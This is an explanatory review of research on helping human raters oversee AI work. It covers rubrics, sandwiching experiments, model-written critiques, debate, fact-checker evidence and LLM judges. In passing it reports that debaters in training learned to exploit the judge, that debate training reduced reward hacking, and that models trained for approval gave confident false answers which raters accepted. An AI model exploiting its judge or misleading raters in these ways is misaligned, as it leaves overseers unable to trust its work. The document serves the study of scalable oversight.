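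The weights matter most when two good responses have different strengths, as in the bus example, because they then determine which one scores higher. If one response meets nearly all the criteria and another meets few, almost any weights will rank the first one higher. This may be why removing the labels made so little difference in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment.

Developers can try to learn the criteria from people's choices instead. Lv and colleagues used experts' overall preferences between reports to train a model to write a separate rubric for each research question. The experts don't have to write down what they value. But they often disagreed, so the model learns from the same disputed judgments that a rubric is supposed to replace.

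Rubric authors can also disagree, as HealthBench's doctors did about changing the dose of an antidepressant. To find out how much the author matters, researchers would need to have several experts independently write rubrics for the same task, score the same responses with each rubric, and check whether the same responses score highest.

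## Giving raters help from AI: critiques, debate and assistants

AI help lets raters find more verifiable errors, such as bugs in code. It can also make raters agree more, but sometimes only because they all accept the same suggestions. There is almost no evidence that it improves judgments of work with no right answer, because nearly every experiment uses questions whose answers the researchers already know.

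### Chat assistants and the sandwiching test

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI work that they could not judge well unaided. These methods are hard to test, because researchers can't tell whether a method improved people's judgments if nobody can judge the work reliably. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a solution called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts score the results only at the end. A method that passes this test might also work on tasks beyond any expert.

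Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version with answer keys in place of experts. People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an error-prone assistant. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. Others came from QuALITY and were about long stories, which people didn't have time to read in full within the five-minute limit.

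| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than both the model alone and people alone. The figures come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded a fifth person who beat the model without its help. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which a real supervisor wouldn't. Their confidence rose faster than their accuracy. On 84 exam questions, the group's combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%, but 19% of its answers to those questions were wrong.

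Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data and found that people did worse on exam questions when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They suspect that participants mostly answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person can't spot the model's mistakes, but it stops working once the model knows everything its supervisors know. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the reanalysis doesn't settle what participants were doing.

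For their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few participants would know, including contract law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time. In the first experiment, 192 people raised their accuracy from 55% to 71% by chatting with the model. The model alone scored 75%, so participants would have done better on average by accepting all its answers.

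The second experiment was closer to checking a report. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers assessed GPT-4's written answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. GPT-4 also gave half of them a list of points worth researching. Those with the list scored 73%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. After the research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. A newer model might suggest better things to check, but it would also be right more often, so people would be more tempted to accept its answers.

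### Critiques of summaries and code

A more direct kind of help is a critique, a written list of an answer's faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI asked raters to list the flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. Some raters also saw up to eight criticisms written by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. With this help they listed about 50% more flaws. In some summaries, the writer had planted a flaw to mislead readers. Raters found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without.

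The extra criticisms were about as sound as the others. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of criticisms valid when raters had help and 73% when they didn't. But because raters made more criticisms with help, the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. The average rating of model-written summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Raters may have been judging more accurately, or reading a list of complaints may have made them too harsh, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

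Two years later, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one, so the researchers knew what there was to find. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors, who took a median of about 50 minutes per review. It also reported more trivial faults and more nonexistent bugs than they did. When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it, their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's. These edited reviews contained fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's, but more than reviews contractors wrote alone.

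Finding more bugs doesn't necessarily lead to better choices. In a separate experiment, contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one of which failed the problem's tests. They had 20 minutes to pick the working solution and couldn't run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference, because it couldn't spot the bugs in these solutions. This experiment resembles RLHF more closely than bug-hunting does, since raters chose between two responses.

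McAleese and colleagues also measured agreement among the contractors who compared critiques. The contractors agreed most on whether a critique mentioned a particular bug that had been described to them. They agreed less on whether it was thorough or contained trivial complaints. They often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary faulty code was better when they had no description of the bug. As with rubrics, raters agreed more when they had a specific fact to look for.

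These results measure agreement about critiques, not whether raters who read critiques agree more about the code. The summary experiment can't show whether help makes raters agree more about summaries either, because each summary had only one rater with help and one without.

### Debate

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that a true answer would be easier to defend than a false one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. A program marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the text. For comparison, other judges questioned a single "consultant", a model that argued for the right answer half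 the time and the wrong one half the time.

| Help | Human judges | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

LLM judges reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when consultants were. This is encouraging because developers could train debaters to be persuasive without knowing the right answers themselves. But Khan and colleagues used only questions that every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous. They also warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story.

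In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with language models as the only judges.

| Questions | Debate compared with a consultant | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| About a text that the judge can't see | better | better, except for the weakest judge |
| Mathematics, logic and general knowledge | better | small gain at most, and worse for some judges |
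| With images | better | no clear difference |

On the tasks with hidden texts, judges did best when the researchers let them read the text. Much of debate's advantage on those tasks seems to come from giving judges facts they lacked. A rater comparing two essays already has both in full, so the results for mathematics and logic are probably a better guide for that kind of rating.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it had picked as correct. When a lone consultant picked a wrong answer, judges usually accepted it. In a debate, judges caught the mistake much more often, but they also rejected more right answers. Someone worried about confidently wrong models may accept that trade-off.

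Two newer studies used human judges who could already have had opinions on the topic. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate raised judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 points, while a consultant lowered it by 1.3 points. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who read a consultant's case.

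The gain is statistically significant, but the percentages fit a group of 92 people, and 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance for a group that size. The people who read debates also started ten points lower than the others, so they had more room to improve. A weighted vote of several people reached 65.3%, but this was the best of several voting and discussion methods tested.

Researchers have also begun training models through debate. Carro and colleagues cite one experiment in which this training reduced reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward) and another in which it improved mathematical reasoning but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Oversight may get harder as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of oversight in four games, in which debate did best but every method succeeded less often as the supervised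 model grew stronger.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

The form of the help can matter as much as its quality. Google DeepMind asked crowdworkers to judge whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*). An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and given a verdict. Different groups of raters saw different parts of its output, and the researchers focused on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest.

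Search results and quotations were the only help that significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, raters who saw only this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did even better when the verdict was right, at up to 86%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing raters an argument for each verdict, as in a one-round debate, neither helped nor hurt their accuracy, perhaps because they ignored the arguments.

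When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence score together lowered their accuracy. A developer who tests an assistant only once, on new raters, could therefore keep using it after it has started to make them less accurate.

### Agreement that comes from the same assistant

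If all raters follow the same assistant, they agree more often whether or not the assistant is right. Suppose each rater working alone is right 70% of the time, with independent mistakes. The raters then get an assistant that is right 75% of the time, and each adopts its answer 80% of the time without being able to tell when it is wrong.

| | Alone | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's accuracy | 70% | 74% |
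| Agreement between two raters | 58% | 86% |
| Kappa | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 84% | 75% |

With the assistant, each rater becomes slightly more accurate and agreement rises sharply, but the panel as a whole becomes less accurate because the raters now share most of their mistakes. A developer who checked only individual accuracy and kappa would conclude that the assistant was a success.

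The results for freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers without a research list look much like those in the right-hand column. Their accuracy averaged 74%, with a standard deviation of only four points. For their scores to be this close, two freelancers must have agreed on roughly 85% of the questions, compared with 62% if they had all been equally likely to err on every question. It would explain this agreement if they had accepted the same answers from GPT-4, although some questions may have been harder for everyone.

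Help doesn't always have this effect. In another round of the fact-checking study, individual raters who saw only evidence were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. Many of their mistakes must still have been independent, or voting couldn't have helped so much.

The best evidence on subjective tasks comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), a study of more than 7,000 judgments from 410 people. Some people saw a language model's suggested label before choosing their own. The suggestions made them more confident but not faster, and they adopted the suggestions so often that the overall mix of labels changed significantly. Several labels could be reasonable on these tasks, so following a suggestion isn't necessarily a mistake. But anyone who used the labels to study what people think would partly be measuring the model's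 suggestions.

There is very little evidence of this kind on long work. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI-written critique, and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have drawn the four raters' attention to what mattered, or anchored them near the same score. With only one paper and four raters, the narrower spread could also be due to chance.

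Discussion can also produce agreement on the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of similar judges, the minority gave up a right answer more often than it corrected a wrong one. The reverse was true in panels of different kinds of judges.

### Language models in place of raters

Some developers use an LLM judge instead of giving human raters an AI assistant, which can be sensible for checking facts. Across all 1,918 sentences in the fact-checking study, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual crowdworkers 75.1%. Using people's majority vote only where the AI was unsure raised accuracy to 89.3%. When those people also saw the evidence, accuracy reached 91.3%, though some of them had taken part before, so practice may explain part of the gain. The researchers took the correct answers from more careful human raters, so they were still measuring accuracy against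 human judgment.

On open-ended work there is no such standard, and developers usually validate an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. GDPval's automated grader nearly met this test: it agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 71% of the time. But a judge can pass by sharing people's mistakes. For example, if every pair contains a correct response and a false but confident one, and each rater independently prefers the false one 60% of the time, two raters will agree on 52% of the pairs. A judge that always picks the false response would pass, because it would agree with a rater 60% of the time, while a judge that always picks the correct response would agree only 40% of the time and fail.

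This is plausible, since raters in other experiments often accepted false answers from a model trained to win their approval. The test becomes circular if raters see the model's suggestions first. Schroeder and colleagues found that language models scored significantly higher against labels that people had chosen with a model's help than against labels that people had chosen alone. The scores were higher because the labels had shifted towards the models' answers, not because the models had improved.

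Disagreeing with people isn't always a fault either. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a language model the same legal cases that human judges had decided in an experiment. The model followed precedent more strictly than the judges did, like law students. Whether that makes it a better judge depends on how free judges should be to depart from precedent, which can't be determined from agreement rates.

Jain and colleagues argue that people will always be needed for at least one kind of judgment, because they are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. That is true of a person's own preferences, but much less clear when a rater has to guess what a stranger would want, as the raters in AttuneBench did. An LLM judge might guess better, and researchers could test this by asking the stranger.

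### Work with no known answer

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that scalable oversight methods are hard to verify, because by definition people struggle to evaluate the tasks that need them. Sandwiching avoids this by bringing in experts at the end, which works if the experts agree. In Hwang and colleagues' study, experts comparing research reports agreed on only 55% of pairs. If non-experts with an assistant matched one of those experts perfectly, they would still disagree with another almost half the time.

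McAleese and colleagues came closest to testing critiques on ordinary open-ended requests. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the supposedly flawless answers.

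Critiques clearly changed people's minds, and some of the problems were surely real. But the comparison overstates the effect of reading a critique, because the critiqued answers were ones CriticGPT had flagged as faulty, while the 6% is for answers rated flawless in general. Nobody had an independent list of the faults in these answers, so some of the lower ratings could be due to false alarms that persuaded the reviewer.

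AI help may also be worse on interpretive questions. Participants who chatted with Bowman and colleagues' assistant found it more useful for facts. When they asked about a story's message, it tended to invent details or rely on weak hints in the text.

Without an answer key, researchers could still test whether an assistant improves raters' judgment or only leads them to defer to it. They could give two groups of raters different assistants. If the help reveals real strengths and weaknesses, the groups' judgments should move closer together. If each group moves only towards its own assistant's view, the raters are deferring. Assistants built from similar models may share biases, though, so agreement between the groups would be weaker evidence than disagreement. Researchers could also compare quick judgments made with an assistant to careful judgments by experts who have several hours to read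 the same work without one.

McAleese and colleagues describe the ideal experiment as training one model on judgments raters made with critiques and another on judgments made without them, then comparing the two models' work. They didn't run it because of the cost. A test suite could decide which model writes better code, but the researchers would need raters again to compare essays or research reports.
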